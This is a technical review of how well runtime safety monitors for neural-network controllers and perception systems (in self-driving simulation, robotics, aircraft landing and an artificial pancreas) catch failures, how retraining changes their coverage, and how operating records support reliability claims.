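The five versions are *checkpoints*, saved at successive points in one training run. To test them, Terrosi and colleagues planned a trip from each of CARLA's 150 predefined locations through 15 others chosen at random. They set up each trip at four traffic levels: 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, double the pedestrians, double the vehicles, and double both. They used four random seeds (starting values for the simulator's chance events) for each combination of trip and traffic level, which gave 600 scenarios per level and 2,400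 in total. Every checkpoint drove all 2,400 scenarios.

### Replaying each crash

Each checkpoint first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The simplest test, repeating the trip with the monitor switched on, could have made the monitor seem to prevent a crash it had never detected. For example, a false alarm early in the trip could have slowed the car, so that it reached the next junction later, met different traffic and avoided the crash.

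Terrosi and colleagues therefore recorded the starting conditions and every controller action, then replayed the trip exactly with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. If the monitor raised an alert in that time and the car avoided the collision, the run ended and counted as a successful intervention. If the monitor raised no alert, or the car braked and still hit something, the run counted as a crash. Coverage is the number of successful interventions divided by the number of crashes without the monitor.

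The simulator reran the whole drive, including the braking, instead of just feeding the old lidar data to the monitor, so the result measures averted accidents and not only alerts.

### How coverage changed with training

The table gives the results for the lightest traffic.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
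| Monitor coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |

The controller crashed more often at checkpoint 3 than at checkpoint 2, so training did not improve it steadily. Coverage also fell unevenly, with most of the drop at the end, between checkpoints 4 and 5.

The monitor made every version safer. With the monitor on, checkpoint 5 was also safer than checkpoint 1 at all four traffic levels, by 45% in the lightest traffic and by 16% in the heaviest. But it did worse than checkpoint 2:

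| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, checkpoint 2 → 5 | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 (−42%) | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 (+4%) |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 (−33%) | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 (+14%) |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 (−26%) | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 (+18%) |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 (−26%) | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 (+14%) |

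Checkpoint 5 was the safest of the five versions at every traffic level without the monitor, but checkpoint 2 was the safest at every level with it. In doubled vehicle traffic, checkpoint 5 on its own had 26% fewer crashes than checkpoint 2, but the monitor missed 40% of them, compared with 25% for checkpoint 2, a factor of 1.6. Since 0.74 × 1.6 is about 1.18, checkpoint 5 crashed about 18% more often than checkpoint 2 when both had the monitor.

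A developer who measured coverage on checkpoint 2 and reused it for checkpoint 5 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. That is 31% below checkpoint 2's rate of 0.154. The car had actually become less safe, with a measured rate of 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

Between checkpoints 4 and 5, coverage fell by 10 to 15 percentage points, but the car with the monitor became safer at all four levels because the controller's improvement outweighed the loss of coverage. A developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would have had no reason to reject checkpoint 5, even though checkpoint 2 was better.

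### Which differences exceed sampling error

Terrosi and colleagues do not report confidence intervals, crash counts or distances. Each run ends at its first crash, so a checkpoint can have at most 600 crashes at each traffic level. Assuming 600 crashes and independent runs gives a rough and rather optimistic estimate of the sampling error.

On these assumptions, coverage in the lightest traffic fell by 19 percentage points, plus or minus 5, between checkpoints 2 and 5. If each checkpoint had only 150 crashes, the margin would be about 10 points. The smallest fall at any traffic level is 14 points, with similar margins, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop. The 39% figure for the prediction's error is about as reliable, because it depends only on the change in coverage. Its range is about 33% to 44% with 600 crashes and 28% to 48% with 150.

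It is much less certain that the car with the monitor became less safe. In doubled vehicle traffic, where crashes rose most, the 95% interval runs from 4% fewer crashes to 45% more. In the lightest traffic, the 4% rise could come from rounding alone, because the published rates with the monitor are products of figures rounded to two decimals. Averaged over all four levels, the rise is 13%, with an interval from 2% to 26%. With 300 crashes per checkpoint and level instead of 600, that interval would include zero.

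The scenarios also reuse the same 150 routes, which makes them less informative than 2,400 unrelated trips, but all checkpoints drove the same scenarios, which may make comparisons between them more precise. The contrast between checkpoints 2 and 5 stands out among ten possible pairs, so some of it may be luck. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that coverage fell, but only tentative evidence that the whole car became less safe than at checkpoint 2.

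### Why the monitor missed more

Terrosi and colleagues suggest that the controller learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to intervene, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. The class-weighted formula describes this kind of change in hazard mix. But they did not report what the car hit or how fast it was going. If the trained controller drove faster, the monitor may also have done worse on the same kinds of situation, and the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate the two effects.

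The crash rates at different traffic levels suggest that the mix of crashes did change. Checkpoint 1 crashed 0.95 times per kilometre in the lightest traffic and 0.97 times in the heaviest, so most of its crashes probably had little to do with other road users. It may have kept running off the road. Checkpoint 5 crashed almost twice as often in the heaviest traffic as in the lightest.

Still, collisions with other vehicles cannot be the whole reason for the low coverage. With twice as many vehicles, checkpoint 5 crashed many more times, but the monitor averted 60% of the crashes, slightly more than the 57% in the lightest traffic. If the additional crashes had been especially hard to avert, coverage should have fallen.

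### How far the result applies

All five checkpoints come from a single training run. The margins above account only for chance differences between trips. Another training run might have produced a controller with different weaknesses, and coverage might have stayed level or risen. Terrosi and colleagues proposed repeating the training to find out how often each outcome occurs.

Earlier results from Terrosi and colleagues show that the size of the effect can vary a great deal. In a February 2021 talk, they described the same kind of controller and monitor, tested on 150 scenarios at each of four difficulties. Coverage for checkpoints 1 to 5 was 75%, 82%, 75%, 77% and 74%. It fell by 8 points between checkpoints 2 and 5, but checkpoint 5 was only 1 point below checkpoint 1. In the 2022 paper, which does not mention the earlier figures, checkpoint 5 averages about 58%. The 16-point difference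 is too large to be sampling error, so the checkpoints, the monitor or the test must have changed.

The simulated car also drove very badly. With the monitor on, checkpoint 5 crashed about once every 8 kilometres in the lightest traffic. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) takes fewer than one accident per 100,000 hours as the level of an average human driver in Germany. Even at 10 km/h, the simulated car would have had more than 100,000 times as many accidents per hour. The experiment needed a car that crashed often, because at the human rate it would take 60 million hours of driving to collect 600 accidents. In a mature car, each retraining may change less, but the remaining hazards may be stranger and harder for a monitor to detect. The experiment can't show which of these two differences matters more.

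The replay method also meant that the monitor could not cause an accident. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps, or roughly two to six alerts a minute at ten steps per second. Several alerts may belong to the same event, but a real car that braked for no reason even once a minute would endanger the traffic behind it. The crash rates with the monitor on leave out any collisions caused by false alarms. They also count every crash equally, whether the car scraped a fence at 10 km/h or hit a group of pedestrians at 50 km/h. False alarms were slightly less frequent with checkpoint 5 than with checkpoint 2 at all four traffic levels, so including the collisions they cause might have narrowed the gap between the two checkpoints.

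Terrosi and colleagues offered their numbers as proof that the effect exists, without claiming that they apply to real cars, and said that the effect might be common or rare in practice. A safety argument therefore cannot assume that it is rare, and developers have to assess the controller and monitor together after every change. The researchers also asked whether using the monitor's alerts in training would worsen the effect. This seems possible, because the controller would then learn to avoid specifically the situations the monitor can detect.

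### Later work on the same question

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Bondavalli, one of the three researchers, later took a different approach in *Crafting ML components in safety critical systems* (2024), proposing classifiers that reject inputs on which they are uncertain so that another component can handle them. Popov and colleagues, in their road-hazard model, treat the monitor as part of the car's perception and driving functions and do not examine how retraining changes its coverage.

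*Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) examines a related problem, in which the vehicle changes and the monitor's assumptions about it become outdated. The monitor was a *shield*, which overrides unsafe actions. When the vehicle's mass and braking force changed but the shield's settings did not, collisions occurred, mostly with high mass and weak brakes. Updating the settings eliminated the collisions.

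The closest result comes from robotics. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated robot arm to place a small cube in a tray. Their monitor was a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. It classified each attempt as a success or failure from a picture of the final position. They kept the monitor fixed throughout, did not use its outputs in training, and repeated the experiment with 20 random seeds.

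The robot succeeded in 67% of attempts before training and 97% after. One type of failure, in which the arm still held the cube above the tray floor, fell from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. But the share of these failures that the monitor classified as successes rose from 31% to 50%. The 95% interval for this increase is 10 to 28 percentage points.

The camera was low and in front of the tray, so the rim hid the gap under the cube if the arm had lowered the cube far enough. In a separate test, the monitor wrongly accepted 148 of 160 cubes held below the rim and none of 160 held above it. Training had removed most of the failures with the cube above the rim, so the share below it rose from 31% to 53%, and coverage fell within one narrowly defined class of failure.

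The share of the robot's failures that the monitor missed rose by a factor of 1.6, the same as for the simulated car in doubled vehicle traffic. But the robot's failures of this type also became nine times rarer, so the undetected ones fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. The car's undetected crashes rose because its crashes without the monitor had fallen by only 26%, too little to offset the lower coverage.

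Guan and colleagues also retrained the robot's controller on all of its own attempts, including the failures. The success rate stayed at 67%, but undetected failures of this type rose from 5.0% to 7.2% of attempts.

The robot's controller was a script with a few adjustable parameters, not a neural network. Guan and colleagues caution that the low failures may have occurred because the script used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube. They had also revised their test procedure after seeing earlier results, and they demonstrated the effect for only one combination of monitor, task and camera position. Unlike a car's safety monitor, theirs evaluated attempts only after they ended, so it never had to act in time to prevent a failure.

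## Benchmark studies of monitors for neural networks

The monitors in the driving and robot experiments worked from outside the controller, one with a lidar and the other with a photograph of the result. Many monitors for neural networks instead use numbers that the network computes, so retraining can change the monitor's inputs. Most research on them concerns perception, the step in which software turns camera images into information such as the position of a pedestrian. Researchers usually test these monitors on labelled images. This is much cheaper than driving, but each result applies to one trained network and one set of images, and the tests usually involve no vehicle.

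### Types of perception monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sorted perception monitors into three types.

An *operating-condition check* tests whether the system is inside its operational design domain. It usually applies fixed rules to measurements such as position or speed, which engineers can verify with conventional methods.

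An *out-of-distribution detector* flags inputs unlike the training data, such as an image much darker than any in that data. Dario and colleagues define it as using only the input and possibly additional sensor data, so it can run before the network does.

An *error detector*, which Dario and colleagues call an "out-of-model-scope" monitor, checks the network's output or the values in its inner layers for signs that the network is wrong about the current input. The simplest version uses the confidence score between 0 and 1 that a classifier assigns to each possible answer, and rejects the answer if the highest score is too low. Feature-based versions record the range of inner-layer values for training images that the network handled correctly, then reject any input whose values fall outside that range. Other versions run several networks and measure how much their outputs differ, or check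 whether a detected object vanishes from one video frame to the next.

Many researchers also call the confidence and feature-based methods "out-of-distribution detectors". Dario and colleagues object to this name because an unusual value inside the network may come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor cannot distinguish between the two.

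What a monitor reads determines how much work developers have to do on it after retraining:

| Monitor | What it reads | Work after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-condition check | Position, speed, weather | None, unless the operational design domain changes |
| Out-of-distribution detector | The input | Refit if the training data changed |
| Error detector, confidence-based | The network's output | Set a new threshold |
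| Error detector, feature-based | The network's inner layers | Rebuild from the new network's values and set a new threshold |

Even a monitor that needs no work needs a new measurement, because retraining may change the hazard mix.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that apply to any of these monitors. The developer first needs a way to score what happens after each output of the network. The *safety return* is a score for how safe the following events are, and the *mission return* is a score for how well the system gets on with its task. The measures are then

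safety gain = average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return without it)

residual hazard = average of (safety return of a perfect network − safety return with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (mission return without the monitor − mission return with it)

The averages cover the whole operational design domain and weight each situation by its probability. Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the hazard of the network without a monitor.

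Nobody can compute an average over every possible situation, so researchers use a set of *n* labelled test images. If they also assume that all wrong outputs are equally dangerous and that rejecting one removes the danger, the measures become simple counts:

safety gain = wrong outputs rejected ÷ *n*

residual hazard = wrong outputs accepted ÷ *n*

availability cost = right outputs rejected ÷ *n*

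Suppose a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and its monitor rejects 120 of those and 80 that the network got right. The safety gain is 0.12 (errors caught), the residual hazard is 0.08 (errors missed) and the availability cost is 0.08 (correct outputs rejected). After retraining, the network is wrong on only 100 images, but the monitor rejects just 30 of them. The safety gain has dropped to 0.03, although the system is slightly safer than before, with a residual hazard of 0.07. A network that makes fewer errors leaves fewer for the monitor to catch, so developers who compare versions should look at residual hazard.

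The share of errors that the monitor rejects equals safety gain divided by the sum of safety gain and residual hazard. Here it is 60% for the old version and 30% for the new. This share has the same role as monitor coverage in the earlier formula, because residual hazard equals the error rate times the share of errors the monitor misses.

A monitor can reject most wrong outputs and still fail to avert many accidents. Guerin and colleagues showed this in CARLA, the simulator that Terrosi and colleagues also used, with a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and whether detected objects moved plausibly between frames. Over 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke or sun flare, it rejected 76% of the wrong outputs at an availability cost of 0.065. When the researchers counted accidents instead, the monitor had averted half of them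 at an availability cost of 0.8. The second availability cost is high partly because they assumed that the car never drives on after an emergency stop. They also assumed that the car stops instantly, so the monitor would avert fewer accidents on a real road.

In another of their tests, a drone had to make an emergency landing in a city. The network proposed landing areas, and the monitor checked each one again at higher resolution. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the researchers scored each proposed area separately, but only about a third when they scored where the drone landed. Rejecting a good area can force the drone to land somewhere worse, and scoring each area separately doesn't account for this.

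### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Many researchers test monitors by mixing ordinary images with unfamiliar ones and counting how many of the unfamiliar ones the monitor flags. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) questioned this practice in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argued that a monitor should reject wrong outputs, and that unfamiliarity is only a substitute for wrongness, based on the assumption that a network gives correct outputs for inputs like its training data.

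A network's *model scope* is the set of inputs on which it is right. A perfect monitor would accept these inputs and reject all others. A network with different weights will probably be right on a different set of inputs, so the perfect monitor changes with retraining. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, however, depends only on the task and the training data, so it would stay the same if developers retrained on the same data, even if the network's errors changed.

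The two detectors disagree in two cases. The out-of-distribution detector rejects a good output when the network handles an unfamiliar image correctly, and it lets an error through when the network gets a familiar image wrong.

It is also unclear where unfamiliarity begins. Guérin and colleagues tested a network on images at increasing brightness. It was right on 93.7% of the originals, 80.4% of the images at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. Researchers might disagree about whether to label the images at twice the brightness as unfamiliar, and their benchmark results would differ for that reason alone. It is much clearer whether an output is wrong, at least for images with reliable labels.

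One benchmark study measured how many of a neural network's errors a perfect out-of-distribution detector would catch. It combined each of three common image collections with nine sets of unfamiliar images: three with new kinds of object, three with changes such as blur, and three with *adversarial attacks*, small alterations designed to make a network fail. With two networks per collection, this gave 54 scenarios. The study simulated the detector by rejecting exactly the images known to be unfamiliar. For new kinds of object, the detector rejected a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse for blur and similar changes, and for adversarial attacks.

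Even those figures overstate the detector's benefit if unfamiliar images are rarer on the road than in the test, where whoever assembled the images chose the mix. Suppose a network is wrong on 7% of familiar images and always wrong on new kinds of object. In a test with 100 images of each sort, it makes 107 errors, and a perfect out-of-distribution detector rejects 100 of them, or 93%. If only one image in a hundred shows something new, the network makes about seven errors on familiar images and one on the new object per 100 images, so the same detector rejects only about 13% of the errors.

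Guérin and colleagues also ran six real monitors through the 54 scenarios and compared them in pairs. The monitors ranked differently at detecting unfamiliar inputs than at detecting wrong outputs. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that draws boxes around the network's internal values for training images, clearly rejected the largest share of wrong outputs but did not stand out at flagging unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor by the usual benchmark, detection of unfamiliar inputs, could therefore pick one that rejects fewer wrong outputs.

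Outside-the-Box improved slightly when the monitor was built without the training images that the network misclassified. These images (127 of 50,000 for one network in the study) tend to produce unusual values inside the network, which stretch the boxes. Leaving them out raised the average share of errors rejected from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The images to leave out are different for every model version, which is another reason to rebuild such a monitor after retraining.

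### How small changes in a network affect detection

Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, studied monitors over the course of training, as Terrosi and colleagues did for a controller. They trained four image classifiers for 200 *epochs*, or passes through the training data. They saved each network every tenth epoch and added its most accurate version, for a total of 21 versions of each. The training data was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes.

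The study tested three detectors on every version. The baseline uses the network's confidence. ODIN first makes a small change to the image that affects familiar images more than unfamiliar ones. OpenMax compares the network's inner values with those of training images and adds an "unknown" class. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), a collection of photographed house numbers, and randomly generated noise.

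Their main measure was the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"). It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector reaches 100% and guessing gives 50%. For the most accurate version of each network, ODIN had these values:

| Network | Everyday objects | House numbers | Random noise |
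|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 87.4% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| VGG16 | 86.5% | 88.2% | 5.5% |
| Wide ResNet-28 | 89.1% | 83.5% | 99.8% |
| Wide ResNet-40 | 87.8% | 89.4% | 83.5% |

The detector performs almost equally well with all four networks on everyday objects. On noise, it is nearly perfect with one network but much worse than guessing with VGG16. Noise activated VGG16 more strongly than real pictures did, so the detector ranked nearly all of the noise as more familiar than the pictures. A new threshold would not help, because it would not change this ranking.

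The range from 5.5% to 99.8% compares four different network designs, so it does not measure how much one design varies between trainings. Two other results are more relevant to that question. Among networks whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, the AUROC varied by up to 10% on everyday objects and up to 20% on house numbers, though this comparison also pools different designs and detectors, which probably explains part of the gap. With VGG16, the design stayed the same, but further training made the detector fail on noise. This problem was absent while the network's accuracy was between 85% and 92% and appeared in later, more accurate versions.

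Poor tuning may explain some of the variation, since Henriksson and colleagues did not retune ODIN and OpenMax for each saved version. But the baseline, which has no settings to tune, also varied. The researchers called the variation worrying because nothing in the training process indicated which networks would have good detection.

On everyday objects, detection generally improved almost in proportion to the network's accuracy. This is consistent with the falling coverage in the driving experiment because the two studies measured different things. A more accurate network may be better at separating house numbers from animals and still make a larger share of its remaining errors on images that look familiar.

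These networks are small and old by today's standards, and Henriksson and colleagues trained each design only once. They also scored the detectors on unfamiliar images rather than on errors. The 2026 robot-arm experiment addressed some of these limitations, but its monitor did not use the controller's internal values, so the experiment cannot show how much a monitor that relies on such values changes when the network changes.

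### Choosing the threshold

Most of these monitors produce a score, and developers have to choose the threshold beyond which the system rejects an output. The AUROC averages over all possible thresholds. A high value means that a good threshold probably exists, but developers may not find it.

Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested how much developers need to know about threats in advance to set the threshold well. They combined three image collections, two networks and four monitoring methods into 24 monitors, and tested each against nine threats, which included new objects, image changes and adversarial attacks. For each of the 216 pairs of monitor and threat, they set the threshold on four sets of images: ordinary images only, ordinary images plus examples of the threat to come, ordinary images plus examples of the eight other threats, or all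 of these. They scored the monitors on how well they detected the network's wrong outputs.

Monitors worked best when their thresholds were set using examples of the threat they would later face. This is a problem for safety monitors, whose main purpose is to deal with unexpected threats. Dang and colleagues pointed out that a developer who had such examples would normally use them to train the network. The finding also casts doubt on published results for monitors that were tuned on part of the test data.

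Adding examples of other threats did not help. They spread the scores so widely that the threshold was set in the wrong place, and examples of the actual threat became too small a share of the total to make a difference. Developers who don't know which threat to expect did best with ordinary images alone, provided they optimised the right quantity.

That quantity was the geometric mean of two shares: the wrong outputs rejected and the right outputs accepted. A monitor that rejects everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its mean is zero. The more common F1 score combines the share of errors rejected with the share of rejections that were justified. If the network is wrong on 80% of the tuning images, a monitor that rejects everything still gets a high F1 of 0.89. In early trials, optimising F1 without correcting for this imbalance produced monitors that rejected every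 test image in 116 of 864 cases.

Dang and colleagues did not retrain the networks, but their result applies to retraining because a threshold is set for one network's scores. Suppose a monitor rejects answers with a confidence below 0.9, and the retrained network is more confident about everything, including its mistakes. The old threshold then lets more errors through, even if the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before. Resetting the threshold on ordinary images is easy, but whether the new threshold will work for an unexpected threat is as uncertain as it was with the old network.

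### A landing study from 2026

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each type on the task of finding the runway in a camera image during an aircraft's approach. Their network was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there, or placed it too inaccurately.

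The operating-condition check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. It had no weather data, so it could not check for fog or rain. The out-of-distribution detector measured four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected images with values at the extremes of the training data. The error detector drew boxes around last-layer values from correct detections in training, much like Outside-the-Box.

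The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| Operating-condition check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Error detector | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

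Together, the monitors cut residual hazard by almost half, from 0.202 to 0.105. But their availability cost was 0.311, which means they rejected correct outputs on 31.1% of all images. Since the network was right on only about 80% of images, the monitors rejected 39% of its correct outputs. Dario and colleagues concluded that this is not good enough for a safety-critical system.

Most of the reduction in residual hazard came from using fewer images. The three monitors rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that share at random would, on average, have removed 41% of the errors and lowered residual hazard to 0.120. Among the accepted images, the network was still wrong on 18%, compared with 20% before monitoring.

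Only the error detector did much better than chance on these images. The network was wrong on 38% of the images the detector rejected, almost twice the overall rate of about 20%. For the other two monitors, the figure was so close to the overall rate that the difference could be luck. Leaving the normal approach, or having unusual brightness, therefore had little to do with whether this network was wrong. These monitors can still be useful, because an operating-condition check also keeps the system out of conditions that nobody has tested.

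Dario and colleagues also tested the monitors on images with added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The error detector rejected only 6% of these errors, compared with 20% of the errors on clean images. The out-of-distribution detector rejected all of them, but only because it rejected every image, including those the network got right. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it rejected just 16% of the errors. A single coverage figure for this detector would therefore depend almost entirely on which disturbances the aircraft meets.

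Dario and colleagues scored each image separately. A real aircraft takes many images during an approach, and a system that combines them might tolerate a few wrong rejections. But consecutive images are similar, so wrong rejections may come in long runs.

The benchmark tested only one trained network, so its results do not include any effect of retraining. If an airline supplier retrained the network on the same images, the operating-condition check and the out-of-distribution detector would work exactly as before. The supplier would have to rebuild the error detector, the only one of the three monitors that was good at picking out errors on clean images. This is mostly automatic, since it takes one run of the training images through the new network. But the new error detector would be a different monitor, and the 20% measured for the old one would no longer describe any monitor in the aircraft.

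### Artificial pancreases and a different "hazard coverage"

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) put faults into the software of such a controller and simulated the effect on patients. Their controller was conventional software, not a neural network, but the study is still useful here because they changed the patient while keeping the controller and the set of faults the same.

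They reported a "hazard coverage" of 6.7% to 92.4% across ten simulated patients, with an average of 33.9%. This is easy to misread as monitor coverage. It is the probability that a fault leads to a hazard when there is no monitor, so a high value is bad. With the same number of faults, the most vulnerable patient would get into danger about 14 times as often as the least vulnerable one. (The figures include some hazards that the faults did not cause: in 7.1% of the hazardous simulations, the patient was in danger before the fault began.)

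One study tested a monitor that checked every command to an insulin pump against a list of rules. One rule forbids reducing insulin when glucose is above its target and rising, and the insulin still active in the body is below a threshold and falling. The researchers learned the thresholds from simulated faults, either for each patient separately or for a group. Group thresholds learned from 70% of the patients did much worse on the remaining patients than those patients' own thresholds. For three patients, the rate of missed hazards was 0%, 1% and 2% with their own thresholds, and 22%, 21% and 28% with the group's. False alarms stayed below 1% in both cases. The rules and the controller were identical, so a developer who had tested the monitor on one patient with that patient's thresholds would have greatly overestimated how well the group's thresholds protect another patient.

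In this study too, the monitor detected far more hazards than it prevented. With individual thresholds, the rule-based monitor missed at most 2% of hazards and warned about two hours ahead on average, but its corrections prevented only 54% of them, since a pump can add insulin but not remove it. A monitor based on a decision tree missed even fewer hazards and warned earlier, yet it prevented only 40% and caused 227 new ones through false alarms, compared with eight for the rule-based monitor. By the definition used for cars, the rule-based monitor's coverage was 54%, although most of the benchmark measures were close to 99%.

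### Using a benchmark after retraining

Guerin and colleagues wrote that their three measures are valid only for the network and operating domain tested, and that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another network. A score measured before retraining is therefore at most a reason to try the same method on the retrained network.

Developers can keep the labelled images, run the new version and its rebuilt monitor on them, and recalculate residual hazard and availability cost within hours. This would reveal a failure as large as the one VGG16 had with noise, if the test set contains that type of input. Developers could not multiply the results by the error rate on the road to estimate the risk there, because the test's mix of images is artificial and because, in a moving vehicle, rejecting an output may happen too late or lead to something worse.

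The share of errors that a monitor rejects is also harder to estimate when the network makes fewer errors. In the landing study, the network was wrong on about 447 of the 2,212 images, enough to estimate the share rejected, 48%, to within about 5 percentage points. If retraining cut the errors to 45, the margin on the same images would be about 15 points. The true margins are wider because many of the images show the same runways. To get back to 5 points, the developers would need about ten times as many labelled images, and another tenfold increase each time the network improved by a similar factor.

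## What operating experience with an old version says about a new one

Vehicles in service meet each kind of hazardous situation as often as it really occurs, unlike a benchmark, whose mix of images is artificial. Every accident they have is one the monitor failed to avert, so counting accidents measures residual risk directly, without a separate coverage figure. But accidents are so rare that a count takes a very long time to become informative, and by then the developers may have replaced the version that did the driving.

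### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a car has the same probability *p* of a fatal accident in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. Its chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. A car with a rate above 3/*n* would therefore have less than a 5% chance of completing *n* miles without a fatal accident, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper confidence bound on *p*. To support a claim of at most one fatal accident per 100 million miles at that confidence level, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one.

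*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with a RAND Corporation study that used the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, showing that a car is as safe as human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

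Even this assumes that failures in different miles are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a sudden change in driving conditions can cause a series of mistakes. If failures come in clusters, a long run without any may only mean that easy conditions have lasted. An assessor who allows for this, but did not have enough confidence in the system beforehand, can eventually lose confidence as failure-free testing continues.

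Retraining violates a more basic assumption, that *p* stays the same. On a strict reading, the old version's miles are evidence only about the old version, so the count restarts at zero for the new one. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, IEC 61508 takes this reading and accepts past use as evidence only if it involves an identical system under identical conditions. A developer who retrains after every 20 million miles could then never claim a death rate better than 3 in 20 million miles, about 14 times the human rate, even if the fleet had driven billions of miles without a death.

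Salako and colleagues thought one could reasonably object that this rule is too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant evidence, only a little less so, though it is hard to work out how much less.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference combines an operating record with the assessor's prior beliefs. The assessor expresses these beliefs as a *prior*, a probability distribution over all possible accident rates, and updates it with the record using Bayes' theorem to get a *posterior*. Very few assessors can justify a complete prior, so they often pick a mathematically convenient curve. When the record contains few or no accidents, that choice can largely determine the answer.

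*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few statements about the prior. Zhao and colleagues use two in their main example. Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car has reached its developers' goal of being a hundred times safer than a human driver. The assessor is also certain that no car can average fewer than one fatal accident per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. Infinitely many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the desired claim after accounting for the test results, and reports that confidence.

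The claim is that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The worst prior puts the whole 90% on cars that only just meet the goal, because they are the least likely of the cars that meet it to have a clean record. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because cars that barely miss the requirement are the most likely of the unsafe ones to have a clean record. Out of 900 cars of the first kind and 100 of the second, about 893 and 47 would still have a clean record after 69 million miles each. A car with a clean record therefore has a probability of 893/940, or 95%, of being the first kind. No prior that fits the assessor's beliefs gives a lower probability, so 69 million fatality-free miles are enough, a quarter of the 275 million.

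The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial belief that the car meets the goal. If the assessor starts out only 10% confident of this, the required distance rises to 476 million miles. No record, however long, can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has expressed no confidence in any lower rate.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90% might come from a monitor that has no learned parts and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It would be hard for verification to justify that figure, because a correctly built monitor can still check the wrong property, as Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged. Vehicles with modest targets need far fewer failure-free miles. For a farm vehicle with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles and a required rate of one in 1,000, the same formula gives about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 under the 3/*n* rule.

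### Believing that the new version is no worse

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to two systems by adding one more belief, a stated confidence that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. Regulators already accept informal versions of this argument. For example, American rules for medical devices have a simplified approval for a device that is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

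Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to cars. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence that the new version is as safe as a human driver.

| Belief that the new version is no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

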